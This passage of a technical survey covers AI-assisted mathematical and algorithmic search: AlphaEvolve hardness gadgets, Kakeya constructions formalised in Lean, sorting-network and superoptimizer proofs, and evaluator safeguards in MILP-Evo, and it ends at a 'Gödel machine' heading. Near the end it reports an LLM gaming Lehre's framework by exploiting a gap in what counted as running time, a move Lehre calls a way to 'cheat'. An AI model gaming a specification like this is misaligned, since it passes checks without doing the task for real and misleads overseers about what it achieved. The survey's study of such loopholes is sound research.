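Ni, who worked with Anthropic's Claude, improved both factors in November 2026 with much smaller gadgets. The gain came from changing the proof around them. Ni kept AlphaEvolve's gadget for t = 0, which has nine vertices and 18 edges. A colouring can cut all 18 edges if x + y + z = 0, and at most 16 otherwise. For t = 1 and t = 2, Ni replaced AlphaEvolve's gadgets, which had 14 vertices and 53 edges, with the four-vertex gadget described above.

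That gadget cannot distinguish a sum of 1 from a sum of 2, so it would be useless in the older proof. But swapping the values 1 and 2 throughout an assignment gives another assignment, in which every sum of 1 becomes 2 and vice versa. If no assignment satisfies much more than a third of the equations, then neither the original nor the swapped one does.

Doubling every edge in the gadget for t = 0 gives it a largest cut of 36 edges if the equation holds and 32 if it fails. If a list has equal numbers of equations for t = 0, 1 and 2, and nearly all of them can hold at once, the average cut can reach nearly (36 + 11 + 11)/3 = 58/3 edges per gadget.

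For the other kind of list, the starting point is the average of the smaller values, (32 + 9 + 9)/3 = 50/3. A gadget gains two edges if its equation holds in the original assignment, and two more if it holds after the exchange. Each condition is met for at most about a third of the equations, so the average is at most about 50/3 + 2/3 + 2/3 = 18. Dividing 18 by 58/3 gives 27/29, or about 0.931.

| | MAX-3-CUT | MAX-4-CUT |
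|---|---|---|
| Austrin and colleagues | 0.941 | 0.988 |
| Nagda and colleagues, with AlphaEvolve | 0.965 | 0.987 |
| Ni | 0.931 | 0.957 |
| Guarantee of the best efficient algorithm | 0.836 | 0.857 |

Ni also proved that no gadgets of any size can bring the factor for MAX-3-CUT below 27/29 if the proof uses only Håstad's theorem about these equations. So a longer search for gadgets could not have improved the factor without a different starting problem or another kind of argument. Two separately written programs checked the proof's certificates in exact arithmetic.

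A different argument already existed for MAX-3-CUT, but it depended on the Unique Games Conjecture, a then-unproved statement about the hardness of approximation. Steven Heilman's *Sharp Hardness for MAX-3-CUT and Quantum MAX-CUT* (2026) uses the conjecture to derive a factor that matches the best algorithm. In October 2026 an OpenAI model proved the conjecture, and Aaronson notes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that the proof comes with a Lean certificate. The factor for MAX-3-CUT is therefore now about 0.836, and stronger factors for MAX-4-CUT probably also follow.

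### Other results from finite structures

In the travelling salesman problem, the aim is to find the shortest round trip through a set of places. Here a hardness factor is greater than 1, and a larger one is stronger. The existing proof mixed its gadget with everything around it, so there was nothing for an evaluator to score. Nagda and colleagues first rewrote the proof so that it depended on the gadget through two numbers, c and s. Roughly, a tour can pass through the gadget at a cost of c if the equation holds, and must pay at least s + 1 if it fails. The hardness factor is then

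(91 + 2s)/(90 + 2c).

The previous gadget had c = s = 13, which gives a factor of 117/116. AlphaEvolve found one with c = s = 10, which raises the factor to 111/110. General-purpose LLMs can also help choose gadgets, as GPT 5.6 did for *Improved Approximation and Hardness Bounds for β-TSP* (2026), which is about a variant of the problem.

A third set of results concerns random graphs in which every vertex has d edges. The question is how small an upper bound on the largest two-colour cut an efficient algorithm can certify. Kunisky and Yu conjectured a connection with *Ramanujan graphs*, fixed graphs that resemble random ones in that all eigenvalues of their connection table except the largest have absolute value at most 2√(d − 1). If a Ramanujan graph has a cut containing an unusually large fraction of its edges, the conjecture implies that no efficient algorithm can certify an upper bound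 below that fraction for random graphs with the same d.

Finding the largest cut of a big graph is hard, so AlphaEvolve searched for a graph and a cut together. The evaluator only had to test the eigenvalues and count the cut edges, which is fast even for large graphs. Earlier examples had at most 12 vertices, while AlphaEvolve's had up to 163. For d = 4, it found a graph with 124 vertices and a cut containing 226 of the 248 edges, or 91.1%, up from 87.5%. The researchers also proved, without AlphaEvolve, that an efficient algorithm can certify a limit of 91.6%, which leaves little room for improvement.

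Anyone can check the graph and its cut, but the hardness result holds only if the conjecture is true. The MAX-4-CUT theorem has no such condition, because Håstad proved the result it builds on.

In a sequel, Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta (2026) used AlphaEvolve to raise the lower bounds for nine *Ramsey numbers*. For example, they showed that R(4,20) is at least 237 with a graph on 236 vertices that contains neither 4 vertices all joined to one another nor 20 vertices with no edges among them. Each result concerns a single size, so it does not need to be lifted to a theorem for all sizes.

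When a finite result has to be extended to all sizes, a proof assistant can check the extension argument as well as the finite object. *Sunflower-Free Uniform Families* (2026) studies collections of sets that avoid a certain pattern of overlaps. The proof assistant Lean has checked its finite examples and the proofs that build large collections from them for every set size from 3 up. The final steps, which derive growth rates from these constructions, are proved only on paper.

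### Kakeya sets

The finite-field Kakeya problem concerns points with d coordinates, each an integer modulo a prime p. A line is the set of p points reached by starting at one point and repeatedly adding the same nonzero vector, called the line's direction. A *Kakeya set* contains at least one complete line in every direction, and the problem is to make it as small as possible.

*Improved lower bound on the size of Kakeya sets over finite fields* (2008) includes a construction that works for every odd prime. In the plane, it takes all points (x, y) for which x + y² is a square modulo p, together with all points for which y = 0. For p = 3, the squares are 0 and 1, and the set contains seven of the nine points:

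(0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1), (0, 2), (2, 2).

A computer could confirm that this is a Kakeya set, and then repeat the test for p = 5, 7, 11 and so on without ever finishing. One line of algebra covers all odd primes. For the direction (a, 1), take the points (a²/4 + ta, t), where t runs from 0 to p − 1. Then

x + y² = a²/4 + ta + t² = (t + a/2)²,

which is always a square, so the whole line is in the set. The only other direction is horizontal, and the line y = 0 covers it.

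In d dimensions, a similar construction contains about 1/2^(d−1) of all the points when p is large. Bukh and Chao (2021) proved in *Sharp Density Bounds on the Finite Field Kakeya Problem* that no Kakeya set contains a smaller fraction. A new construction can therefore improve only the smaller terms in the formula for the size.

Georgiev and colleagues looked for such improvements with what they call AlphaEvolve's *generalizer mode*. The LLM had to write a program that builds a set for any given prime. The evaluator ran the program on many large primes and averaged the sizes of the sets, after adjusting for p. In three dimensions, one program produced sets with

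p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points, for primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. For p = 5, this is 53 of the 125 points. The best previous formula had the same first two terms, plus an error term that could grow in proportion to p.

### Why success on many primes is not a proof

Consider the formula n² + n + 41. It gives 41 for n = 0, 43 for n = 1 and 47 for n = 2, all of them prime. It continues to give primes for every n up to 39, which makes 40 successes in a row. For n = 40 it gives

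40² + 40 + 41 = 40 × 41 + 41 = 41² = 1,681,

which is not prime. A loop that tested only the first 40 values would give the claim "n² + n + 41 is always prime" a perfect score.

A limit on the failure rate, like the one for the packing rule, wouldn't help here, because even a tiny failure rate would make a statement about all primes false. AlphaEvolve has also found patterns that eventually stop holding. On a related problem, it slightly improved a published construction with tricks that, according to Georgiev and colleagues, happened to work well for small primes.

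Still, the tests were useful evidence. A construction that works on many large primes is much more likely to follow a general rule than one that works on a single prime, and it gives mathematicians a definite statement to try to prove. Sometimes a finite number of tests can complete a proof. Two polynomials of degree at most 3 are identical if they agree at four values of p. Checking four suitable primes would therefore prove the formula for every suitable prime, but only if somebody had already proved that the size of the set is such a polynomial.

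### From Deep Think to Lean, and back to people

When a construction did well on many primes, the researchers gave the program to Deep Think, a Google AI system for long reasoning, and asked it for a proof and a formula for the construction's size. They then compared the formula with the actual sizes for several primes. A mismatch would have exposed a mistake, so a match gave them some confidence in the proof.

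For one construction in three dimensions, they also used AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes formal proofs, to translate Deep Think's argument into Lean. The result no longer depended on Deep Think being reliable or on which primes the evaluator had tried, although people still had to check that the formal statement was the one they meant. The formalization worked because the argument was long but elementary, and mathlib, Lean's library of formal mathematics, already contained the necessary background.

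In four dimensions, AlphaEvolve's sets have

p⁴/8 + 19p³/32 + 11p²/16 + O(p^(3/2))

points, again for primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. The last term means an error of at most some constant times p^(3/2). Deep Think's proof showed that this error comes from elliptic curves, a type of cubic curve whose number of points varies irregularly from one prime to the next. The proof was too difficult for AlphaProof. Nor could the researchers test the formula against the actual sizes, because the constant is unspecified and a large enough one would fit any finite list of numbers. They had to check the proof by hand, and did the same for a construction in five dimensions.

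AlphaEvolve's output was less directly useful for *Nikodym sets*, in which every point of the space lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. Its first construction in three dimensions used complicated surfaces that Deep Think had trouble analysing. The researchers simplified the idea by hand, added a random choice of points, and got smaller sets than AlphaEvolve's. Terence Tao's *New Nikodym set constructions over finite fields* (2025) credits AlphaEvolve and Deep Think with inspiring the initial ideas, but humans produced all of its final proofs.

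## Sorting programs: correct on every input, and sometimes proved shortest

Many short sorting programs only compare numbers and move them around, so a finite set of tests can prove that such a program works on every input. Tests don't give this guarantee in general. For example, n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 to 39, but not for n = 40. Proving that no shorter sorting program exists is harder, and for four numbers it took a computer two weeks.

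### Three comparisons for three numbers

A *comparator* swaps the numbers in two positions of a list if they are in the wrong order. A *sorting network* is a fixed sequence of comparators that sorts every list of a given length. For three numbers, one such network compares positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 2 again. It sorts all eight lists of zeros and ones:

| Input | After 1–2 | After 2–3 | After 1–2 |
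|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 000 | 000 | 000 |
| 001 | 001 | 001 | 001 |
| 010 | 010 | 001 | 001 |
| 011 | 011 | 011 | 011 |
| 100 | 010 | 001 | 001 |
| 101 | 011 | 011 | 011 |
| 110 | 110 | 101 | 011 |
| 111 | 111 | 111 | 111 |

According to the *0–1 principle*, a network that sorts every list of zeros and ones sorts every list. To see why, suppose a network leaves a larger number u ahead of a smaller number v. In the input list, replace every number that is at least u with 1 and every other number with 0. Each comparator still puts the smaller number first, so every position holds the digit for the number it held in the original run. The output has a 1 (for u) ahead of a 0 (for v), so the network also fails on a list of zeros and ones.

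For example, without its last comparator the network turns 3, 2, 1 into 2, 1, 3. Replacing 1 with 0, and both 2 and 3 with 1, gives the input 1, 1, 0, which the shortened network turns into 1, 0, 1.

Two comparisons are not enough to sort three numbers. Each comparison of two different numbers has two possible results, so two comparisons have at most four combinations of results, but three different numbers can arrive in six orders. At least two of these orders therefore give the same results, and the program moves the numbers the same way for both. No single rearrangement sorts two different orders, so the program fails to sort at least one of them. This proof also covers programs whose second comparison depends on the result of the first.

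For longer lists, counting the possible orders gives a weak lower bound. Eleven numbers have about 40 million orders, so sorting them takes at least 26 comparisons, but *An Answer to the Bose-Nelson Sorting Problem for 11 and 12 Channels* (2020) proved by computer that a sorting network needs at least 35 comparators, and a network of that size was already known. The program that proved the lower bound also produced a certificate, which a formally verified checker accepted. *Formalizing Size-Optimal Sorting Networks* (2015) describes an earlier checker for such claims that answers "yes", "no" or, if an error occurs, "maybe", so that an error cannot be mistaken for a proof.

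The smallest network that sorts 31 numbers has between 141 and 180 comparators. *Infinity Machine* (2026) reports that an AI agent tried to find one with fewer than 180. Its evaluator could test a network on all 2³¹ lists of zeros and ones in about 8 to 15 seconds. The agent removed each of the 180 comparators in turn and found that none of the shortened networks sorts every list. A different network with 179 comparators might still sort every list.

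### Superoptimizers

A *superoptimizer* searches for the shortest or fastest machine-language program that computes the same function as a given one. In 1987, Massalin, in *Superoptimizer*, described a program that tries every sequence of one instruction, then every sequence of two, and so on until one matches the original. One test case was the function that returns 1 for a positive number, 0 for zero and −1 for a negative number. A compiler needed nine instructions for it, and the search found four:

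```
add   d0, d0    # double x; the carry flag is now 1 if x < 0
subx  d1, d1    # d1 = -carry, so -1 if x < 0, otherwise 0
negx  d0        # the carry flag is now 1 if x is not zero
addx  d1, d1    # d1 = 2*d1 + carry
```

The last line gives −2 + 1 = −1 for a negative number, 0 + 0 = 0 for zero and 0 + 1 = 1 for a positive number.

Massalin first checked candidates exactly, by comparing logical formulas. This handled 40 programs per second, which was too slow for programs longer than three instructions. Running each candidate on a few inputs instead raised the rate to 50,000 per second, and the search reached programs of 12 instructions. Massalin then inspected the surviving programs by hand.

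To show that no shorter program works, it is enough to have tests and rules for skipping sequences that a shorter sequence could replace. A program that fails a test is certainly wrong, so the search can reject it without losing a correct one. Showing that the program found is correct takes more than tests, which is why Massalin's inspection mattered. The shortest length also depends on the instructions available. The same function takes four instructions on the Motorola 68000 and three on the Intel 8086.

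Enumeration becomes impractical when a processor has hundreds of instructions. *Stochastic Superoptimization* (Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken, 2012) introduced STOKE, which changes a program at random instead. STOKE always keeps a change that improves the program's score and sometimes keeps one that worsens it, so the search can move on from a program that no single change would improve. The score combines an estimate of the running time with the number of wrong output bits on a set of tests. Counting wrong bits gives partial credit to programs that are partly correct, and it is much faster than proving a program correct, which the system could do fewer than 100 times per second.

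The most promising programs then go to a solver for *equivalence checking*. The solver translates the old and the new program into logical formulas and looks for an input on which their outputs differ. If it proves that none exists, the programs agree on every input, most of which were never tested.

STOKE found a version of a multiplication routine from the OpenSSL cryptography library that was 16 lines shorter than a standard compiler's output and 1.6 times as fast. It also proved this version equivalent to the original. Schkufza and colleagues believe that no faster program exists for that processor, but a random search cannot prove this because it never tries most programs.

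STOKE handles only code without loops, in which the number of steps is fixed. *SuperCoder* (2025), which uses LLMs as superoptimizers, notes that earlier research concentrated on very short programs without loops.

### Returning each failing input to the generator

In *counterexample-guided synthesis*, the generator proposes a program that works on all the inputs collected so far, and a solver searches for an input on which the program fails. If it finds one, that input is added to the collection and the cycle repeats.

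Suppose the generator looks for the shortest network that sorts three numbers, using any comparators it likes. By the 0–1 principle, the solver has to consider only the eight lists of zeros and ones. One possible run is:

| Inputs collected | Proposed network | Fails on |
|---|---|---|
| none | no comparators | 110 |
| 110 | 1–3 | 010 |
| 110, 010 | 2–3, 1–2 | 100 |
| 110, 010, 100 | 1–3, 2–3 | 101 |
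| 110, 010, 100, 101 | 1–2, 2–3, 1–2 | nothing |

In the third row, for instance, the generator has to find a network that sorts both 110 and 010. No single comparator does this, so the generator proposes 2–3 followed by 1–2. The solver finds that this network turns 100 into 010, so 100 is added to the collection. Once the collection has four inputs, none of the nine networks with two comparators sorts them all, so the run also proves that two comparators are too few.

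The cycle must end if there are finitely many possible inputs. Each failing input is new, because the proposed program already works on all the collected ones. The cycle must also end if there are finitely many possible programs, because each failing input permanently rules out at least the program that failed on it. Both arguments assume that the solver always reaches an answer and that the generator finds a program that fits the collected inputs whenever one exists. An LLM generator doesn't meet the second condition, so the cycle may stall even though a solution exists.

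The method can still be slow. Ullrich and Hack (2024), in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, used it to find an 11-instruction kernel (a short sorting program without jumps) that sorts three numbers. The search took 25 minutes, compared with 44 minutes when the solver received all six orders of the numbers at the start. Neither version found a kernel for four numbers.

### How AlphaDev checked its programs

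AlphaDev, a Google DeepMind system described in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023), searched for sorting programs by reinforcement learning rather than with an LLM. The search was set up as a game in which each turn adds an instruction to the program. The reward depends on how well the program sorts a set of test lists and on either the program's length or measured running time. For lists of fixed length, the programs consist of comparisons, moves, which copy a number, and *conditional moves*, which copy a number only if the last comparison had a certain result.

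Here, one comparator takes four instructions: a copy to a spare register (a storage slot in the processor), a comparison, and two conditional moves. Three comparators therefore take 12 instructions. Loading three numbers from memory and storing them again takes six more, so the usual program has 18 instructions.

AlphaDev found a program that sorts three numbers in 17 instructions. The usual program first puts two of the numbers, B and C, in order, and later computes the smallest of A, B and C. Since B is already no larger than C, AlphaDev's program computes only the smaller of A and B, which saves an instruction.

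The evaluator ran each program on every possible ordering, including those with ties: 13 lists for three numbers, 75 for four and 541 for five. A program that only copies and compares numbers takes the same steps on 5, 9, 7 as on 1, 3, 2. Such a program therefore sorts every list of a given length if it passes the tests for that length, so the evaluator is sound.

The test lists need to include ties. Suppose a program copies A into a register if A is less than B, and copies B into it if A is greater. If the two are equal, the program copies neither, and the register keeps its old contents. Ullrich and Hack tested their programs only on lists without ties, and their argument that this is enough overlooks such cases.

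Lists of eight numbers have 545,835 orderings, too many to test for every candidate, so Mankowitz and colleagues looked for a way to test only lists of zeros and ones. The 0–1 principle doesn't hold for all programs of this type, because a program can compare two numbers and then move a third. Their supplement gives a program with 26 instructions that sorts all 16 lists of four zeros and ones but turns 4, 3, 2, 1 into 2, 2, 3, 4. They proved that the principle holds if every conditional move involves only values within the range of the two just compared. They restricted the search to such programs, so 256 tests were enough for eight numbers.

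AlphaDev also produced a routine that decodes numbers in a Google data format about three times as fast as the existing one. The evaluator tested it on 80 inputs that cover common cases. These tests don't prove that the routine is always correct, because it does arithmetic on its input and so the argument about orderings doesn't apply.

### Which lengths are minimal

AlphaDev's programs were no longer than the best human ones:

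| Numbers to sort | Human benchmark | AlphaDev |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 instructions | 17 |
| 4 | 28 | 28 |
| 5 | 46 | 42 |

Mankowitz and colleagues claimed to have proved minimality only for programs that sort three numbers. They wrote that a brute-force search through about 10³² programs, with some pruning, took more than three days and found none shorter than 17 instructions. This approach was infeasible for four or more numbers.

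Within weeks, *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (Neri, 2023) presented two shorter programs. One has 14 instructions and uses a loop. The other has 15 instructions and no jumps. It combines the results of three comparisons into an index, then uses a small table to look up where each number belongs. The claim that no shorter program exists was therefore false as worded, because it didn't restrict which instructions a program could use.

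Ullrich and Hack confirmed the claim for programs that use only moves, comparisons and conditional moves. They assumed that the numbers are already in registers, which removes the six loads and stores and leaves 11 instructions. Their search found all 5,602 solutions of that length and none shorter. They also proved that the shortest such program for sorting four numbers has 20 instructions.

There are about 10⁴⁰ programs of 20 instructions for four numbers, too many to try one by one. The search recorded what each partial program leaves in the registers for each of the 24 possible input orders. If two partial programs of the same length leave the same contents, any ending that completes one also completes the other, so the search kept only one. It also dropped any partial program that had overwritten the last copy of a number, because no later instruction can recover that number. Neither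 rule can remove every shortest program.

Another rule dropped partial programs that had made less progress than the best ones. With this rule, the search took 2.4 seconds to find a program that sorts four numbers, but the rule might have removed a shorter one. Ullrich and Hack turned the rule off for the proof, and the search of all programs with 19 instructions then took two weeks. Testing only lists without ties does not weaken this lower bound, since a program that fails on any such list is wrong. The proof depends on the search code being correct, because it has no separately checked certificate like the one for networks on 11 numbers.

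Adding eight loads and stores to the 20 instructions gives 28, the length that both AlphaDev and human programmers had reached. AlphaDev probably found no shorter program because none exists. The proof doesn't fully establish this, because AlphaDev's programs can keep a number in memory, which frees a register. Neither group proved a minimum for five numbers.

### Shortest is not fastest

Neri's fastest program compiles to 18 instructions, one more than AlphaDev's, but AlphaDev's took 1.07 to 1.29 times as long to run in offline tests on four combinations of compiler and processor. Programs of equal length also differ in speed. Ullrich and Hack timed all 5,602 of their shortest programs for sorting three numbers, and the slowest took 10.9 milliseconds on a test that the fastest finished in 5.8.

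The ranking depends on where the program runs. In Ullrich and Hack's tests, their best program was faster than Neri's inside a quicksort but slightly slower inside a mergesort. Mimicry AI's *Faster Sorting Beyond DeepMind's AlphaDev* describes a program with nine instructions, some of which process several numbers at once. This program took 13% to 41% less time than AlphaDev's on most processors and 9% more on one.

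Mankowitz and colleagues found that length predicts speed very well for programs without jumps. Among programs with jumps that sort up to five numbers, longer ones tended to be faster. So they also trained AlphaDev directly on measured running times, and benchmarked the final programs on 100 machines. LLVM, an open-source compiler project, added versions of AlphaDev's programs for sorting three, four and five numbers to its standard C++ library. Sorting five numbers became up to about 70% faster in typical tests, but sorting long lists of decimal numbers became about 1% slower on one Intel processor.

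A proof that a sorting program is the shortest possible holds for every processor with the same instructions. Running time depends on the processor, the surrounding code and the data, so a claim that a program is the fastest usually rests on measurements alone.

### Solvers that prove a matching bound

An exact solver can prove optimality without listing every candidate, by computing a bound along with its solution. A common type works on *mixed-integer linear programs* (MILPs), in which some or all of the unknowns must be whole numbers and all the conditions are linear inequalities. Suppose x and y are whole numbers, neither of them negative, and the aim is to make 5x + 4y as large as possible while

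6x + 4y ≤ 24 and x + 2y ≤ 6.

The choice x = 3, y = 1 gives 19. Multiplying the first inequality by 3/4 and the second by 1/2, then adding them, gives 5x + 4y ≤ 21, so the best value is between 19 and 21. The *optimality gap* is the difference between the bound and the best value found, divided by the value found. Here it is 2/19, or about 10.5%. A solver that runs out of time can still return its best solution with this gap, which limits how much better any other solution could be.

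If fractions were allowed, x = 3 and y = 1.5 would reach 21. Since y must be whole, the solver can *branch* into two cases:

- If y ≤ 1, adding 5/6 of the first inequality to 2/3 of this one gives 5x + 4y ≤ 20⅔. The value is a whole number, so it is at most 20.
- If y ≥ 2, multiplying x + 2y ≤ 6 by 5 and subtracting 6y ≥ 12 gives 5x + 4y ≤ 18.

The choice x = 4, y = 0 gives 20, so it is optimal. The solver could also have avoided branching by adding a *cut*, an extra inequality that removes fractional solutions but no whole-number ones. Adding one eighth of the first inequality to one quarter of the second gives x + y ≤ 4.5, so any whole-number solution must satisfy x + y ≤ 4. This cut lowers the bound to 20 at once.

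*MILP-Evo* (Nie, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used an LLM to rewrite two rules in the solver SCIP, one that chooses which of the available cuts to add and one that chooses which variable to branch on. If the rewritten rules only make these choices, they can affect how fast the solver runs and whether it finishes in time, but not whether a finished proof is correct. Every available cut is supposed to be valid, so any selection of them is valid too. Whichever variable the solver branches on, the two cases together still contain every whole-number solution.

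Code that went beyond these choices could make the solver report a wrong answer as the proved optimum. If it added the cut x + y ≤ 3, it would remove the best solution, x = 4 and y = 0, and the solver would return 15. If a branching rule dropped the case y ≤ 1, the solver would return 18. The proof would be equally unsafe if the LLM rewrote the code that creates cuts or computes bounds.

MILP-Evo's evaluator therefore requires that selected cuts come from SCIP's own list and that the branching rule makes a legal branch. The score is the average solving time, provided SCIP ends every run with the status "optimal". The checks matter because a solver that has wrongly discarded solutions may finish sooner and still end with that status. Comparing its answers with an unmodified solver's would expose an error whenever the optimal values differ. The evaluator records these values but doesn't use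 them in the score.

The gains in speed were uneven. The LLM developed the rules on easy problems, and Nie and colleagues then tested them on harder ones with a limit of one hour each. The new rules solved all 50 problems that involved finding the largest set of points in a graph with no two joined, while SCIP's own rules solved 18. On the hardest auction problems, the new rules were slower, taking 382 seconds on average compared with 308 for SCIP's own.

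## Universal search and Gödel machines: what can be proved about the search itself

A solver such as SCIP offers a guarantee about the search as well as the answer. If every unknown is a whole number within fixed limits, branching can produce only finitely many cases, so the solver eventually finishes. LLM-driven loops have no such guarantee and usually stop when the budget runs out. Mathematicians have proved that some very general searches always succeed, but the time bounds in those proofs are often extremely large.

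### Levin's universal search

In *Universal Sequential Search Problems* (1973), Leonid Levin studied problems whose answers are quick to check, such as finding a proof of limited length. Trying every possible answer solves all of them but takes exponential time. By Levin's theorem, each such problem has an algorithm as fast as any other, apart from a constant factor and an added term that depends on the length of the input.

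The guide *Algorithmic Information Theory* introduces *Levin search* with an example of two programs. If you don't know which one is faster, you can run them alternately and get an answer in at most twice the time the faster one needs alone. Levin search does this with all programs at once, giving each program of L bits a 2^(−L) share of the computing time. It has to check every output, since most programs print nonsense or never stop.

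The shares must not add up to more than 1, and they don't if no program is the beginning of another. For example, the codes 0, 10, 110 and 111 have shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. A program of length L has a share of 2^(−L), which is the chance that a series of coin tosses spells it out. Because no program is the beginning of another, the tosses can spell out at most one, so the shares add up to at most 1.

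A single processor can work in phases:

```
for i = 1, 2, 3, ...:
    for each program p of length at most i:
        run p from the start for 2^(i - length(p)) steps,
            including the check of its output
        if the output passes the check: return it
```

Phase i takes at most 2^i steps, because the shares add up to at most 1. Suppose a program of length L finds an answer and checks it in t steps. It finishes in the first phase for which 2^i is at least 2^L × t, so that phase takes fewer than 2 × 2^L × t steps. The earlier phases together also take fewer than 2 × 2^L × t steps, so the whole search takes fewer than 4 × 2^L × t. Running the programs in parallel removes the factor of 4 and gives the usual bound of 2^L × t.

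For a 50-bit program (only about six characters of text) that takes 1,000 steps, the bound is 2^50 × 1,000, or about 10^18 steps. At a billion steps per second, that is 36 years.

Levin search is optimal in the theorem's sense because the factor 2^L does not grow with the problem. Suppose the 50-bit program finds n-bit answers in n² steps. Levin search then takes at most 4 × 2^50 × n² steps. Once n exceeds 64, this is less than the 2^n needed to try every answer, but both numbers are then above 10^19.

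A concise programming language helps because, as Levin points out in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, every wasted bit doubles the time. Another remedy is to replace 2^(−L) with a better guess about which programs are promising. *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (2018) limits search time in this way, using the probability that a given policy assigns to the steps leading to a solution. If an LLM assigned the right program a probability of one in a million, a search that divided its time in proportion to such probabilities would need about a million times the program's running time. For a program that takes 1,000 steps, the search would take a second instead of 36 years.

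Levin search requires a quick check of each answer. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) replaces the check with a proof. Hutter's algorithm goes through all possible proofs, collects programs that provably meet a specification within a provable time limit, and runs the one with the lowest limit. On large inputs, it takes at most about five times the proved limit of any such program, as long as the limit is quick to compute. Finding the proof adds a fixed number of steps. If the shortest proof is 1,000 bits long, about two lines of text, that number is above 10^302 by Hutter's formula.

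### Loops that keep their best candidate

Suppose a loop always keeps its best candidate, and at every step, whatever has happened before, the generator has a probability of at least p of proposing an optimal solution. The chance that the first step misses is at most 1 − p. If it misses, the chance that the second step misses too is again at most 1 − p, so the chance of two misses is at most (1 − p)². After t steps, the chance that the loop has never proposed an optimum is at most

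(1 − p)^t,

which approaches 0 as t grows. An exact evaluator never lets a worse candidate replace an optimum, so the loop cannot lose one after finding it. The average wait is at most 1/p steps.

This theorem applies to useless searches as well as good ones. Randomly guessing a hidden 100-bit string satisfies it with p = 2^(−100), but a computer making a billion guesses per second for a year would have about one chance in 40 trillion of finding the string.

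An LLM generator may not satisfy the condition. A language model computes a positive probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), but many systems discard the least likely tokens before choosing one. Some programs then have zero probability. A limit on output length excludes other programs.

The probability must also stay above some fixed p. Suppose it is 1/4 at the first step, 1/9 at the second, 1/16 at the third and so on. It is always positive, yet the chance of missing forever is

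(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16)… = 1/2.

Something like this could happen in a loop that fills the LLM's prompt with increasingly similar programs. Jiang and colleagues warn that an LLM that sees only the parent program tends to make the same kinds of changes repeatedly. Adding an occasional random program would make the theorem apply again, but p would be too small for this to matter in practice.

### OneMax and the value of partial credit

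Proving a useful time limit requires showing that the search makes progress. In *OneMax*, a standard test problem, the score is the number of positions in which a candidate matches a hidden string of n bits. A simple evolutionary algorithm flips each bit of its current string with probability 1/n and keeps the new string unless it scores lower.

Suppose k bits are still wrong. The chance that the algorithm changes exactly one of them and nothing else is

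k × (1/n) × (1 − 1/n)^(n−1),

which is at least k/(en), where e is about 2.718. The average wait for an improvement is therefore at most en/k steps. Since k can only fall, the total is at most

en(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n),

which grows like n log n. For 100 bits this is about 1,410 steps. If every bit is wrong at the start, the chance of reaching the optimum in one step is 100^(−100), so the convergence theorem would only have limited the average wait to 10^200 steps.

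OneMax is easy because every correct bit raises the score. Silva (2026), in *The program is still there*, calculates what happens when several parts of a candidate must be right together. In one family of problems, the unknown bits form blocks, and the score rises only when the next block is completely right. With 100 unknown bits, even the best search that learns only from scores must test this many candidates on average:

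| Bits per block | Candidates tested |
|---|---|
| 1 | 51 |
| 10 | 5,116 |
| 20 | 2.6 million |
| 100 | 6.3 × 10^29 |

This is a reason to give partial credit during a search, even if only complete solutions count at the end. An LLM also reads the problem description, so these figures don't limit it directly. Silva proves that, under certain conditions, each bit of knowledge about a problem's structure can at best halve the remaining search.

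### No free lunch

The *no-free-lunch theorem*, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, states that all searches perform equally well on average. It makes these assumptions:

- there are finitely many candidates and finitely many possible scores;
- every way of assigning scores to candidates is equally likely;
- a search never tests the same candidate twice;
- performance depends only on the scores seen after a given number of tests, and not on computing time.

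With three candidates, A, B and C, that each score 0 or 1, there are eight possible assignments of scores. If A is tested first and scores 1, four assignments remain. B scores 1 in two of them, and so does C, so the result for A gives no reason to prefer either. The same holds for any number of candidates, because under the second assumption the scores seen so far carry no information about the rest.

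Real problems don't satisfy that assumption. There are 2^(2^100) ways to assign a score of 0 or 1 to every 100-bit candidate. Fewer than 2^8,000,001 programs fit in a megabyte, so almost none of these assignments has an evaluator anyone could write. The evaluators people do write usually have some structure that a search can exploit.

Levin search doesn't violate a theorem of this kind, although *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) remarks that a universal solver sounds too good to be true and likely to violate one. The guarantee for Levin search depends on the length of the program that finds the answer. If the scores are random, the shortest such program is usually about as long as the answer. For a 100-bit answer, the bound is then around 2^100 steps, which is no better than trying every possible answer.

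### Running times proved in Lean

The OneMax calculation covers one algorithm that people designed and analysed. In *Agentic Algorithm Design*, Lehre (2026) had LLMs do both. An LLM proposes a search algorithm and a *potential*, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how far the algorithm is from an optimum. It must then prove in Lean how fast the potential falls. If the potential falls by at least δ per step on average, the expected time to reach 0 is at most 1/δ. The system never runs the algorithms to compare them.

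Each run started from random guessing, which takes expected time on the order of 2^n. With recent Claude models, 12 of 15 runs produced an algorithm and a complete proof. Nine of these proofs gave polynomial time bounds for algorithms that do only limited computation between tests.

Lehre invented one of the problems so that the LLM could not have seen a solution. A hidden cycle connects an even number of points, and the task is to choose as many points as possible without choosing two neighbours. The score is misleading, and Lehre proved that the simple evolutionary algorithm takes exponential time. The LLM's algorithm starts at one point, tests pairs until it finds a neighbour, and continues from there, colouring the points alternately in two colours. It then chooses all the points of one colour. Finding each new neighbour takes about n tests, so the total is on the order of n².

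A proved limit on the number of steps can be far too high. For OneMax, the LLM designed almost the same algorithm as the one above, which takes on the order of n log n steps, but proved a limit on the order of n³. The limit is so high partly because the system's theorem assumes the slowest rate of progress throughout.

The specification also had a gap, because it measured running time only by the number of candidates an algorithm scored. For vertex cover, an NP-hard graph problem, one LLM designed an algorithm that tests every pair of points to learn the whole graph, computes the best solution without scoring any more candidates, and then proposes it. Lean correctly accepted an upper bound on the order of n³ tests, although computing the solution may take exponential time. Lehre describes this as a way to "cheat" the framework.

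These proofs cover the algorithms that the LLMs designed. No theorem guarantees that the design process will succeed, and three of the 15 runs stopped without a complete proof.

### The Gödel machine

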